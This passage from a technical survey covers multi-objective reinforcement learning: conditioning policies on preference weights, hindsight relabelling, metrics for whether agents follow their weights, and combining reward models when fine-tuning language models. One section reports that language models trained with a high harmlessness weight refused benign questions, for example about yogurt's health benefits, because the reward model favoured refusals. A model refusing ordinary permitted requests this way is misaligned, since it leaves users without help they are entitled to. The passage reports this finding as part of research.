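| Hopper | 2 | 228 | 233 | 231 | 248 |
| Hopper | 3 | 158 | 162 | 151 | 176 |
| Ant | 2 | 216 | 214 | 134 | 398 |
| Ant | 3 | 136 | 120 | 109 | 222 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 311 | 367 | 354 | 556 |
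| Building | 9 | 3,310 | Over 5 days | 3,440 | 3,500 |

CAPQL and PCRL each ended with a single policy on the humanoid. This was a training failure, because D³PO's much higher scores show that better policies existed. A single policy can be the correct result when it is best for almost all weights, as in the sea world with a pressure objective.

However, the training budget affects the ranking. C-MORL scored higher in its own tests on the two-objective hopper, the humanoid and the building. Ambadkar and colleagues explain that those tests used older versions of the robot tasks and six to eight times as many steps as stated, because the stated figure left out parallel simulations. One network seems to learn faster than a set of policies, as one would expect if the policies share skills. It is less clear whether it still performs better when experience is plentiful.

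The diversity penalty also conflicts with exact optimisation. The best policy in the maze is the same for all hay weights between 0.4 and 0.6, but the penalty discourages the network from using one policy across that range. A user with linear utility therefore gives up a little utility for a smoother response to the weights. The penalty doesn't specify which way the returns should move, so a robot could satisfy it by switching to a different gait with the same speed and energy use. Ambadkar and colleagues note that D³PO can't reach concave parts of the front because it still maximises a weighted sum.

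To reduce conflicts between different weights, *COLA* (2025) uses a shared internal representation for skills that are useful under all weights, and adds a term that limits interference in the value estimates.

### Relabelling with the trade-off the agent achieved

Relabelling old steps with random weights is fairly safe. A more ambitious version adapts hindsight experience replay, a technique for training robots to reach a given place. If the robot ends up somewhere else, the algorithm relabels that place as the target, which turns a failure into a successful example. The multi-objective equivalent replaces the requested weights with the trade-off the agent achieved, rescaled to sum to one. A trip to stash 4, worth (0.7, 0.4), would get the weights (0.64, 0.36).

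The analogy is imperfect because a place that the robot reached is a valid target by definition, whereas a guinea pig with weights of (0.64, 0.36) should go to stash 1, not stash 4. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) tested the substitution with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, usually with 16 runs per setting. Of the 36 combinations, the substitution lowered expected utility in 19, made no clear difference in 16 and raised it in one. The worst loss was about four standard deviations.

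Some of the harm in earlier versions came from a bug. The usual rescaling replaces negative numbers with zero, so an objective with negative values, such as energy cost, can never receive any weight. This corrupted 86–100% of the relabels on four tasks with such costs. Fixing the bug removed all of the harm on one version of the ant task. The results above already include the fix.

The rest came from training on a shrinking range of weights. Suppose a hopping robot falls over after a few dozen steps. The run produces a short forward shuffle whatever weights the user requested, and relabelling assigns every step the weights that match the shuffle. After many such runs, the critic has been trained on only a small part of the weight space, and its estimates elsewhere are poor.

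Bonin and colleagues measured the damage as the share of weight vectors at which the agent earned less than 90% of what it earned without relabelling. That share averaged 69% in the settings where relabelling did harm. The limits of weighted sums don't explain the loss, because the same algorithms did better at the same weights without relabelling.

The evidence also counts against the explanation that the relabels are just noisy. An off-policy critic can learn from a step under any weights because it recomputes the target for those weights. In 34 of the 36 settings, the critic's errors were smaller on relabelled steps than on ordinary ones. Early falls make the problem worse, but the harm can occur without them. Disabling them on the two-objective hopper cut the harm from 2.86 standard deviations to 0.51, yet two robots whose runs never end early had some of the largest losses.

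The most informative test varied the share of steps with new weights, again on the two-objective hopper with CAPQL:

| Share of steps relabelled | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on expected utility, in standard deviations | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.49 | −3.48 |

Training on a moderate number of original weights is enough to keep the critic accurate across the range. To fix the problem, Bonin and colleagues move each requested weight vector only a quarter of the way towards the achieved one. If the user asked for (0.2, 0.8) and the agent achieved (0.9, 0.1), the critic trains on (0.375, 0.625). With this one setting, 16 of the 19 harmed combinations recovered, and the average share of badly served weights fell from 69% to 6%. One combination that relabelling had left unharmed got worse.

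These results seem to contradict *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2026), which applied the same idea to CAPQL. In Bonin and colleagues' tests, CAPQL never clearly benefited. Both findings could be right if the earlier implementation leaves enough original weights in the buffer. PD-MORL avoids the problem because it draws its new weights independently of what happened in the run.

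Broader training helps the network learn the map from weights to policies, but the map still has jumps. Bonin and colleagues point to work by Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) that removes the jumps by replacing the weighted sum with a smoothed Chebyshev score. Small changes in the weights then produce only small changes in the best returns, so the network has a continuous function to learn. However, the weights are no longer exchange rates between objectives, so a user who knows how much each objective is worth can't simply enter those values as weights.

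## Measuring whether an agent follows its weights

A weight-conditioned network can ignore its weights, or respond to them backwards, and still do well in a published comparison. Most of the usual scores are calculated from the set of outcomes an agent produced, regardless of which weights produced which outcome.

To see the problem, suppose an experimenter runs three agents in the guinea pig's maze, each at hay weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The obedient agent goes to the best stash for its weights, which is stash 2 at 0 and 0.25, stash 3 at 0.5, and stash 1 at 0.75 and 1. The reversed agent visits the same stashes in the opposite order, so it fetches hay for users who want carrot. The fixed agent always goes to stash 3.

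| Score | Obedient | Reversed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume, reference point (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Sparsity (lower is meant to be better) | 0.52 | 0.52 | Undefined |
| Expected utility, best outcome in the set | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Expected utility, outcome actually produced | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| Average cosine similarity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation, for either food | 0.95 | −0.95 | Undefined |

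### The standard scores

Hypervolume is the most widely reported. For a set F of value vectors and a reference point r,

HV(F; r) = volume of the union of the boxes [r, V] over all V in F.

In the maze, stash 3 alone gives a hypervolume of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and stashes 1 and 2 each add a strip of 0.04. A set that completely dominates another always has the larger hypervolume, a useful property that many other scores lack. But Hayes and colleagues object that hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user values. Stash 4 would add 0.04, as much as stash 1, although no user with linear utility would choose it. If the reference point moves to (0, 0), stashes 1 and 2 add nothing and all three agents score 0.36.

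Sparsity measures the gaps between outcomes. If N is the number of vectors and F_d(i) is the i-th largest return on objective d,

SP(F) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_d Σ_i (F_d(i) − F_d(i+1))².

Park and Sung (2025), in *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, justify preferring low sparsity by noting that, between fixed endpoints, the sum of squared gaps is smallest when the gaps are equal. But in practice neither the endpoints nor the number of vectors is fixed. Adding a near-copy of stash 3, worth (0.61, 0.59), cuts the sparsity of the obedient agent's set from 0.52 to 0.34 but helps almost nobody. Doubling every reward quadruples sparsity. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) rescales each objective before computing sparsity, to remove its correlation with hypervolume. With a single outcome the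 formula divides by zero, and *LEMUR* (2026) cautions that a front that has collapsed to one solution can appear to have excellent sparsity.

Zintgraf, Kanters and colleagues (2015), in *Quality Assessment of MORL Algorithms*, wanted scores that express what the user gets. One of their proposals is expected utility, which for linear users is

EU(F) = E_w[ max over V in F of w·V ].

For the obedient agent this is the average of 1, 0.75, 0.6, 0.75 and 1, or 0.82. The reversed agent gets the same score because its set contains the right stash for every user, even though the network never takes most of them there. The maximum makes sense for a stored set of policies, where a program can look up the best one. A conditioned network selects the behavior itself, so the fair version replaces the maximum with w·V_w, where V_w is the return the agent produced at w. *C-MORL* (2024) already uses the executed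 results for single-network methods, and *BEAVER* (2025), a benchmark with varied environments, defines expected utility by the policy selected for each weight vector. The term "expected utility" can therefore refer to different measures in different papers.

An average can also hide users who do badly. Zintgraf and colleagues also proposed maximal utility loss, the most that any user loses by choosing from the agent's set instead of the full set of optimal policies. For the fixed agent this loss is 0.4, and it falls on users who want only one food. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports an agent's score at the weights where it does worst. The fixed agent and the obedient one both score 0.6 on this measure, so it doesn't test obedience either.

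All of these scores also require measured returns. Hayes and colleagues warn that a network's value estimates can be noisy or biased, and they recommend running each policy separately before anyone chooses from the set.

Cosine similarity does compare each outcome with the weights that produced it:

cos(w, V) = w·V / (‖w‖ ‖V‖).

*PD-MORL* (Basaklar, Gumussoy and Ogras, 2022) and PCRL (Yang and colleagues) both use the cosine similarity between weights and returns. This score detects the reversed agent, but the fixed agent still scores 0.84, because an outcome in the middle is never far from any weights. The score also can't show which objective an agent neglected. At equal weights, returns of (0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.6) both score 0.95. Even the obedient agent scores below 1, since the best stash for weights of (0.25, 0.75) has no hay.

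### A correlation for each objective

De las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the response to the weights directly. They treat a conditioned agent as a map from each weight vector w to the returns V_w, and define its controllability on objective d as

CO^d = E_w[ f^d(w, V_w) ],

where f^d scores how well the returns match the weights. Total controllability is the sum over objectives. For linear weights, they assume that each return should rise with its own weight, and they measure this with Spearman's rank correlation:

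ρ^d = cov(R(W^d), R(V^d)) / (σ_R(W^d) · σ_R(V^d)).

W^d and V^d are the weights and returns for objective d across all the tests, R replaces each number with its rank, and σ is the standard deviation of the ranks. A value of 1 means the returns rise in the same order as the weights, −1 means the order is reversed, and 0 means no relation. The agent that follows its weights scores 0.95 rather than 1 because some of its returns are tied.

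De las Heras Molins and colleagues want the response to be both predictable and distinguishable. Rank correlation measures predictability well but distinguishability poorly. An agent whose hay return gradually rises from 0.600 to 0.604 as the hay weight increases gets a perfect score, even though the change is too small for a guinea pig to notice. They recommend Spearman's rank correlation over Kendall's when returns should be roughly proportional to weights. But both use only ranks, so neither can distinguish a steady increase from a sudden jump.

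### Three games

The experiments compare MOPPO, which receives the weights, with two baselines that do not: ordinary PPO trained on a single reward, and MOPPO with the weight input removed. A useful score should at least distinguish the full MOPPO agent from the baselines, since it is the only one a user can steer.

The agents played three games. In Tetris, they earned rewards for clearing several lines at once, dropping pieces quickly and rotating them. In Snake, 256 snakes shared a grid, and each earned 0.1 for eating food, earned 0.01 for eating a dead snake's remains and lost 1 for a collision. The third game was a simplified multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) in which two teams of five tried to avoid death, gain experience and destroy towers.

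For each algorithm and game, de las Heras Molins and colleagues trained 30 agents with different random seeds, then tested the best ones on 30 batches of episodes. The conditioned agent got a different weight vector for each batch, and these vectors were evenly spaced over the triangle of possible weights.

| Game | Agent | Hypervolume | Sparsity (×1000) | Expected utility | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
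| MOBA | PPO | 1.330 | 0.4 | 2.307 | 0.788 |
| | MOPPO, no weights | 0.345 | 0.6 | 1.648 | 0.764 |
| | MOPPO | 0.365 | 7.2 | 1.690 | 0.848 |
| Snake | PPO | 1.168 | 0.5 | 1.990 | 0.783 |
| | MOPPO, no weights | 0.310 | 0.4 | 1.762 | 0.760 |
| | MOPPO | 1.021 | 8.8 | 1.971 | 0.783 |
| Tetris | PPO | 0.127 | 0.1 | 5.680 | 0.651 |
| | MOPPO, no weights | 0.118 | 0.0 | 5.706 | 0.646 |
| | MOPPO | 0.428 | 23.4 | 5.817 | 0.716 |

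In Snake, PPO scores higher than the conditioned agent on hypervolume and expected utility and ties with it on cosine similarity, even though PPO cannot respond to weights. Sparsity separates the conditioned agent from the others, but the conditioned agent gets the worst score in every game because its outcomes vary. The expected utility scores are best-in-set, meaning they use each agent's best batch for each weight vector. PPO ran the same policy in all 30 batches, so this method partly rewards luck.

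The rank correlations for the conditioned agent are much more informative:

| Game | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | Avoiding death, 0.520 | Experience, 0.737 | Towers, 0.056 |
| Snake | Food, −0.160 | Corpses, −0.655 | Avoiding death, 0.959 |
| Tetris | Combos, 0.874 | Drops, 0.733 | Rotation, 0.695 |

All the correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.001) except those for towers and food. The Tetris agent responds well to all three weights. In a separate demonstration, the experimenters switched the weights halfway through a game, from combos and drops to rotation alone, and after a short lag the agent began rotating pieces far more often. In Snake, only the collision weight works as intended. The three Snake correlations sum to 0.14, and reporting only that total would hide both the excellent control over collisions and the inverted control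 over corpses, which is a good reason to report each objective separately.

However, a controllable agent isn't necessarily useful. The largest possible hypervolume in these tests is 1.1³, or about 1.331. PPO almost reached it in the MOBA, so its single policy came close to the best result any agent achieved on all three objectives at once. A user can steer the conditioned MOBA agent, but mostly among policies that are worse than PPO's under any weights.

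### When a negative correlation means failed training

As shown earlier, with an exact solver, raising one weight while keeping the ratios among the others fixed never lowers the return on that objective. The 30 test vectors don't keep those ratios. In the maze with lettuce, moving weight from carrot to hay reduced the amount of hay, so a test that always moved weight this way could produce a negative correlation even with perfect training.

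Over the whole triangle, though, these effects cancel out. If the test weights are uniformly distributed, the hay weight is independent of the ratio of carrot weight to lettuce weight. Among weight vectors with the same ratio, the hay return never falls as the hay weight rises. The overall rank correlation must therefore be zero or positive, however closely the objectives are linked. Thirty evenly spaced vectors only approximate a uniform distribution, so the −0.160 for food could be an accident of the sample, but −0.655 is much harder to explain this way.

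Failed training is therefore the most likely explanation for the corpse result, possibly because of the reward sizes. At equal weights, one collision cancels out 100 corpses. With a weight of 0.9 on corpses and 0.1 on collisions, it still cancels out 11. Over most of the triangle the corpse reward hardly affects training, so the number of corpses a snake eats probably depends on its other behavior. A snake that avoids collisions lives longer and has more time to eat. Since the weights sum to one, a high corpse weight usually comes with a low collision weight, and the snake dies sooner. An exact solver would learn to stay alive in order to eat, but an undertrained network might not. De las Heras Molins and colleagues also suspect the reward design.

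The argument about exact solvers assumes that the environment stays the same, but in Snake the environment includes the other snakes. If they all run under the same weights, a high corpse weight sends every snake after the same corpses, and each may get fewer even if it plays as well as it can. The published correlations can't rule out this possibility.

A correlation near zero is also ambiguous. Destroying a tower earns 4.53, while a unit of experience earns 0.00169, so attacking towers may be best under almost any weights. Even a perfect agent's correlation would then be close to the reported 0.056.

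A sharper test would compare the policies in pairs. With an exact solver, any two weight vectors must satisfy the inequality derived earlier, (w′ − w)·(V′ − V) ≥ 0. In a single-agent game, if a pair violates this by more than sampling noise, at least one of its policies is not the best for its weights. Thirty test vectors give 435 pairs to check.

It is also unclear how typical these correlations are. De las Heras Molins and colleagues selected runs by game performance and return under equal weights, which could favour agents that are more or less controllable than average. The significance tests account for variation across the 30 weight vectors but not across training seeds.

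### Ordering and coverage on a larger benchmark

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar correlation on 19 problems in which an agent allocates a simulated city's resources. For each objective, they sweep its weight from 0 to 1, draw the other weights at random, and check whether the returns rise in order. The ordering score is this correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and averaged over objectives and sweeps, so 0.5 means no relation. The algorithm compares the returns with a sorted copy of themselves, so an agent can score 1 even if its returns stay flat over parts of a sweep, as long as they never fall.

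If each sweep keeps the ratios of the other weights fixed, an exact solver for weighted sums always scores 1, so a lower score means training failed. If the ratios change at every step, even an exact solver can score below 1. The published algorithm can be read either way.

On the three largest problems, which have 100 types of demand and five objectives, higher coverage went with weaker adherence to the weights. The table gives hypervolume in millions, then the ordering score.

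| Problem | Plain network | Graph network, simple pooling | Graph network, attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6, 0.86 | 9.3, 0.72 | 14.2, 0.67 |
| 6b | 4.2, 0.87 | 7.9, 0.74 | 14.6, 0.70 |
| 6c | 7.9, 0.82 | 25.2, 0.63 | 33.7, 0.54 |

On problem 6c, the network with the best hypervolume barely responds to its weights in the intended order. Some users might still prefer it, because with five objectives, quadrupling the hypervolume is equivalent to raising every return by about a third, which could easily be worth more than precise control. For users with linear utility, the expected utility of the outcomes each network produces would settle which is better, but neither score in the table does.

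The smaller problems show both kinds of disagreement. On problem 5c, two methods reached 92% and 90% of the ideal hypervolume, but their ordering scores were 0.65 and 0.92. On problem 1c, envelope Q-learning had an ordering score of 0.92 but reached under 7% of the ideal hypervolume, so it responded in the right order but got poor results. Because there were only five seeds and results varied widely on the hardest problems, Jiang and colleagues advise reading the comparisons between methods as trends.

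They also report the share of an agent's outcomes that none of its other outcomes dominates. A low share means that some users get a result when the same network, given other weights, could have produced one at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. But an agent that always produces the same outcome scores 100%, so this measure can't detect a network that ignores its weights.

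### The same weights in a changed environment

A network that follows its weights in the environment where it trained might not follow them in other environments. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight algorithms on six domains, with five seeds each. They changed features such as gravity, friction, body masses or maze layout after every training episode, then tested the agents on a fixed set of variations.

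Raw hypervolumes are hard to compare across environments because the achievable returns differ. Teoh and colleagues rescale each objective to the range of the best known front for that environment, then divide the agent's hypervolume by that front's. A score of 1 means the agent matches the best known front, which usually comes from specialists trained only in that environment. The best algorithm scored 0.66 on a lunar lander, 0.56 on a hopping robot, 0.41 on a humanoid, 0.37 on a grid with lava, 0.28 on a running cheetah and 0.07 on Super Mario Bros.

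The size of the failure depends on which score is used. On Super Mario, the same algorithm averaged 0.12 on the hypervolume ratio but 0.47 on the equivalent ratio for expected utility. Both ratios score the whole set of outcomes, so neither measures whether raising a weight still has the intended effect. On the lava grid, Teoh and colleagues looked at the routes the agents took. In one test environment, a specialist took the optimal route under each of three weightings, while the general agent wandered at random and happened to pass over the goals, which probably accounts for much of its score.

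They also found that one goal can call for different weights in different environments. The hopping robot's original single reward pays mainly for speed and for staying upright. Teoh and colleagues looked for the episodes in which a multi-objective agent earned the most of this reward, and recorded its weights:

| Environment | Forward speed | Torso height | Energy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
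| Slippery floor | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Slippery floor, uneven masses, loose joints | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

These weights come from single best episodes, so the exact numbers are noisy. Torso height isn't part of the original reward, and its weight is probably a proxy for not falling over. Still, a user who had found good weights on a normal floor would have needed to search again on a slippery one, even though their goal was the same.

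## Weights over several reward models in language models

Language models can have several objectives too. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the rewards arrive when the response is complete. The rewards usually come from reward models, which are separate networks that score responses. To make one, developers ask people which of two responses is better on some quality, such as helpfulness, and train a network to score the preferred response higher. The usual way to use several reward models, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes, is to fine-tune the language model on a weighted sum of their scores. The developer may fix the weights before training, or users may choose them afterwards.

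Reward models are imperfect, and a language model trained only to maximise their scores can write worse text. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the language model before this stage of training, and this penalty changes how the weights affect the trained model.

### The best policy under a penalty

Let r(y) be the vector of scores for a response y to some prompt. The policy π maximises

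E[w·r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(w·r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Substituting it into the objective gives

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

Z doesn't depend on π, and the KL term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. So π* is the best policy. It gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(w·r/β). *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula and similar ones for other penalties.

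Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a detailed answer that scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal that scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. The reference model gives each response half the time. The table shows how often the best policy gives the detailed answer.

| Weight on helpfulness | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 45% | 50% | 55% | 65% | 73% |
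| β = 0.1 | 12% | 50% | 88% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| No penalty | 0% | Any | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With a penalty, the policy changes smoothly as the weights change. CAPQL gets the same effect from its entropy bonus, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that entropy regularisation can make the map from rewards to policies continuous in language models. But a weight of 0.6 can mean 55% or 88%, depending on a training setting that the user never sees.

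The effect of a weight also depends on the scale of each reward and on the reference model. If the helpfulness model's scores were three times as large, a weight of 0.6 would produce the detailed answer 80% of the time at β = 1, and an even split would need a weight of 0.25. If the reference model gave the detailed answer only 10% of the time, a weight of 0.6 with the original scores would raise that to 12% at β = 1 and 45% at β = 0.1.

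Smoothness doesn't help much with compromises. Suppose there is a third response, equally likely under the reference model, that answers part of the question and scores (0.4, 0.4). At equal weights and β = 0.1, the best policy gives this response 16% of the time and each of the other two 42%. The average scores are balanced, but a user who asks once will probably get one of the extremes.

The penalty also means that raising one objective's weight and lowering the others in proportion can reduce the return on that objective, which never happens when a policy maximizes the exact weighted sum. Suppose two equally likely responses have scores (1, 3) and (0, 0). Raising the first objective's weight from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the better response's weighted score from 2.6 to 1.4. At β = 1, its probability falls from 93% to 80%, and the average score on the first objective falls with it. Without a penalty,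 the policy would choose the better response at either weight. With one, the response's probability depends on the size of its weighted score, which shrinks as weight moves to the objective with the smaller scores. Raising one weight still never reduces the return on its objective if the user leaves the other weights alone, so that the total exceeds one.

### Combining models trained on one reward each

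The most direct way to serve many users is to train a separate model for every weight vector. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, 11 weight vectors took 102 GPU hours, even with a fairly small model. Training one model per reward is cheaper, and the formula for π* shows how to combine them. If each model πᵢ is the best policy for its own reward, then

π₁(y)^w₁ × π₂(y)^w₂ × … ∝ π_ref(y) exp(w·r(y)/β),

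because the weights sum to one. Multiplying the models' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, therefore gives the best policy for the weighted sum. Shi and colleagues apply this rule one token at a time, which is an approximation, and they have to run every model for every token.

One experiment applied weights to three models tuned for coding, safety and general response quality. As the weight on the coding model rose from 0.33 to 0.57 and then 0.75, the score on a programming test rose as intended, from 22 to 35 and then 45. But the score at nearly equal weights was lower than that of any of the three models alone (42, 26 and 27). Weights can also be negative if they still sum to one. In another test, lowering the weight on a safety-tuned model from 0 to −4 reduced the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9. A developer who offers this kind of control would need to restrict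 the weights, since a negative weight reverses the effect of safety training.

An earlier method, *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023), avoids running several models at once. It fine-tunes one copy of a model on each reward and then averages the copies' parameters, θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, with coefficients that sum to one. Averaging usually fails for networks trained from scratch, but it works well for networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. On two summarisation tasks, the averaged models traced almost the same front as models trained separately for each weight vector. The area between the front and an ideal point, where lower is better, was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the separately trained models on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts.

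Rame and colleagues also work out when averaging is optimal. Suppose each reward falls away from its peak θᵢ as a quadratic function of the parameters:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives

θ = (w₁η₁θ₁ + w₂η₂θ₂ + …) / (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + …).

The best model is a weighted average of the fine-tuned copies, so averaging them can produce it. The right coefficients are proportional to wᵢηᵢ, where wᵢ is the user's weight on reward i and ηᵢ measures how steeply that reward falls as the model moves away from the copy tuned for it. If the first reward falls four times as steeply as the second, a user with equal weights needs coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2. Rame and colleagues suggest either using the weights themselves as coefficients or trying several mixtures on held-out examples. The second option is safer, but it requires knowing the user's reward function.

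In a real network, a reward may fall steeply along one parameter and gently along another. Unless the ratio between the two rewards' steepness is the same for every parameter, the best model needs a different coefficient for each parameter, but a soup has only one coefficient per copy. Rame and colleagues bound the resulting loss for two rewards. If the rewards are weighted equally and each copy beats the other by the same margin on its own reward, the loss is at most 3% of that margin when the steepness differs by up to a factor of 2, and at most 17% when it differs by up to a factor of 10.

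Li and colleagues call the quadratic condition "highly restrictive" and note that it doesn't hold for MDPs in general. The condition is most plausible when fine-tuning barely changes the parameters, which is also when the copies differ least. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, the best policy can lie outside the soup. They point out that reversing the signs of two matrices in an attention layer leaves the network's output unchanged, but averaging the altered network with the original would cancel those matrices. A shared starting point makes such a mismatch unlikely but doesn't rule out milder ones.

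### Telling one model the weights

The other approach is to train a single model conditioned on the reward weights. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that describe the weights in the prompt from methods that use them to alter the model's parameters. Among the parameter-based methods, CLP feeds the weights into the attention layers, and HoE uses them to select among small expert modules.

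*Which Preferences to Train On?* puts the weights in the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Its method, MAESTRO, trains the model with PPO on the weighted sum of rewards and keeps shifting the training weights towards those where the model currently scores worst. Sampling training weights mostly near equal was good enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it collapsed the front for humour and helpfulness.

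The paper compares MAESTRO with four other methods on a dataset of mostly harmful questions. Bone Soups is a version of rewarded soups that trains each copy on a lopsided mixture of rewards. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and learns from labelled examples. Panacea builds the weights into small added layers. The last two columns give the average weighted reward at the requested weights.

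| Method | GPU hours | Harmless and helpful | Humorous and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Bone Soups | At least 18.8 | 1.12 | 1.23 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 1.32 | 1.51 |

On summarisation, MAESTRO came third on this score, behind Panacea and Bone Soups. Panacea's results come from a reimplementation, and Bone Soups ran without one of its steps, so the gaps may partly be due to the experimental set-up.

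After training on one pair of objectives, the model responded to weights on the other pair over a range four to five times as wide as the untrained model did with the same prompts. The base model was LLaMA-2-7B, released in 2023, and a current model might follow such percentages better without special training.

A model can also follow its weights and still give responses the user doesn't want. On a second dataset, models with a high harmlessness weight refused to answer questions like "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The reward model used in training gave these refusals high scores, while a different harmlessness model gave them low ones. Changing the weight moves the language model towards whatever the reward model measures, which here wasn't quite harmlessness. The problem affected every method in the comparison.

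### One Model for All

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, try to make the returns match the weights. Their method, multi-objective control (MOC), puts the weights at the start of the prompt and trains with PPO. It adds a penalty when the squared difference between the average rewards and the weights exceeds a tolerance. At each step it balances the penalty against the weighted sum, using the shortest-vector rule for conflicting gradients. An approximation avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective, so a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one 48 GB graphics card.

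This makes the weights targets as well as exchange rates. He and colleagues illustrate the difference with Fishwood, where fish and wood add up to about 100 however the agent divides its time. A weight of 0.3 on wood should give roughly 30 wood and 70 fish under MOC, while exactly maximizing the weighted sum would give no wood. They count getting no wood as a failure to follow the weights, though it is the best result for a user with linear utility.

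For language models, the rewards need rescaling before they can be compared with weights. MOC subtracts the running average from each reward, divides by twice the standard deviation and adds 1. A weight of 1 therefore corresponds to an average score, and a weight of 0 to a score two standard deviations below average. The penalty alone would discourage above-average responses, so the weighted sum has to push the model toward better ones.

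He and colleagues measured controllability with Kendall's rank correlation:

| Objectives tested | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | Rewarded soups | Separate model per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| All three, average | 0.66 | 0.33 | Not reported | Not reported |

With two objectives, MOC has little room to outperform the baselines, although the separate models covered only 5 weight vectors while the other methods covered 11. The two-objective score also ranks pairs of rewards by their direction from a fixed point, so it can be perfect even if both rewards fall at some step. MOC kept its perfect score on four groups of weights not seen in training.

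On the harder test with three objectives, MOC's correlations were 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness. A perfect ordering would score about 0.95, because some of the 11 test vectors share weights. Even an exact solver might score lower, since the ratios among the other weights also vary. Still, a user who raises the helpfulness weight can't count on a more helpful response.

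Removing one part of the training objective at a time, with a different base model, shows that MOC needs both:

| Training objective | Rank correlation | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum and penalty | 0.96 | 10.9 |
| Weighted sum only | 0.56 | 6.3 |
| Penalty only | 0.02 | 1.9 |

The reward models did all the scoring. The sample responses are less convincing than the correlations, because they change with the weights but none is good advice. When asked how to get close to a crocodile, the model with full weight on helpfulness suggested approaching slowly or throwing food, and with full weight on humour it recommended a very big hat. At equal weights it suggested enchantments and leather armour.

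### Weights that developers set

Changing the weights set before training can also have very little effect. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and lowered the length weight from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. On AIME competition problems, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong responses by at most 1.3 percentage points. That share clearly rose only at 0.25.

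Liu and colleagues explain that the model maximises the easier reward whatever its weight. The exchange rate between the rewards may also explain much of the result. With a length weight of 0.5, a long response increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 50 percentage points. Before this training, the model exceeded the length limit on 86% of its AIME responses and got 55% right. After training with equal weights under GRPO, a common algorithm, it exceeded the limit on 2% and got 50% right. The extra length added only about five percentage points of accuracy on average, so even a perfect optimiser would keep most responses short at all four weights.

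The training algorithm can also change the exchange rate between rewards. GRPO samples several responses to the same question, adds up each one's rewards, and rescales the totals by their standard deviation. Liu and colleagues' alternative, GDPO, rescales each reward separately before applying the weights. This stops a reward with large values from dominating, but it makes rare failures count for more. If half of 16 responses are too long, each of those gets a rescaled length score of about −1. If only one is too long, it gets −3.75, so the effective weight on length grows as the model learns to obey the limit.

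It worked better to give the length reward only to short responses that were also correct, so that a wrong answer earned nothing. If short responses are right 40% of the time and the length weight is 0.25, a long response is now worthwhile if it is right more than 50% of the time, compared with 65% before. With this reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses. At full weight, GDPO's AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The new reward replaces the weighted sum of correctness and brevity with a non-linear utility function applied to each response, which is the ESR criterion.

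## Finding out which trade-off a user wants

A developer who sets a length weight of 0.25, or a user who drags a slider, has to express a preference as a number. They could instead pick a policy from a list, say which of two policies they prefer, or let a program infer their preference from what they do. People are much better at some of these tasks than at others.

### Stating weights

Since at least the 1970s, decision analysts have studied the weights people state when judging apartments, student grades or pollution controls. They usually scale each objective from 0 to 1, so the weights have to change whenever the range of available outcomes changes.

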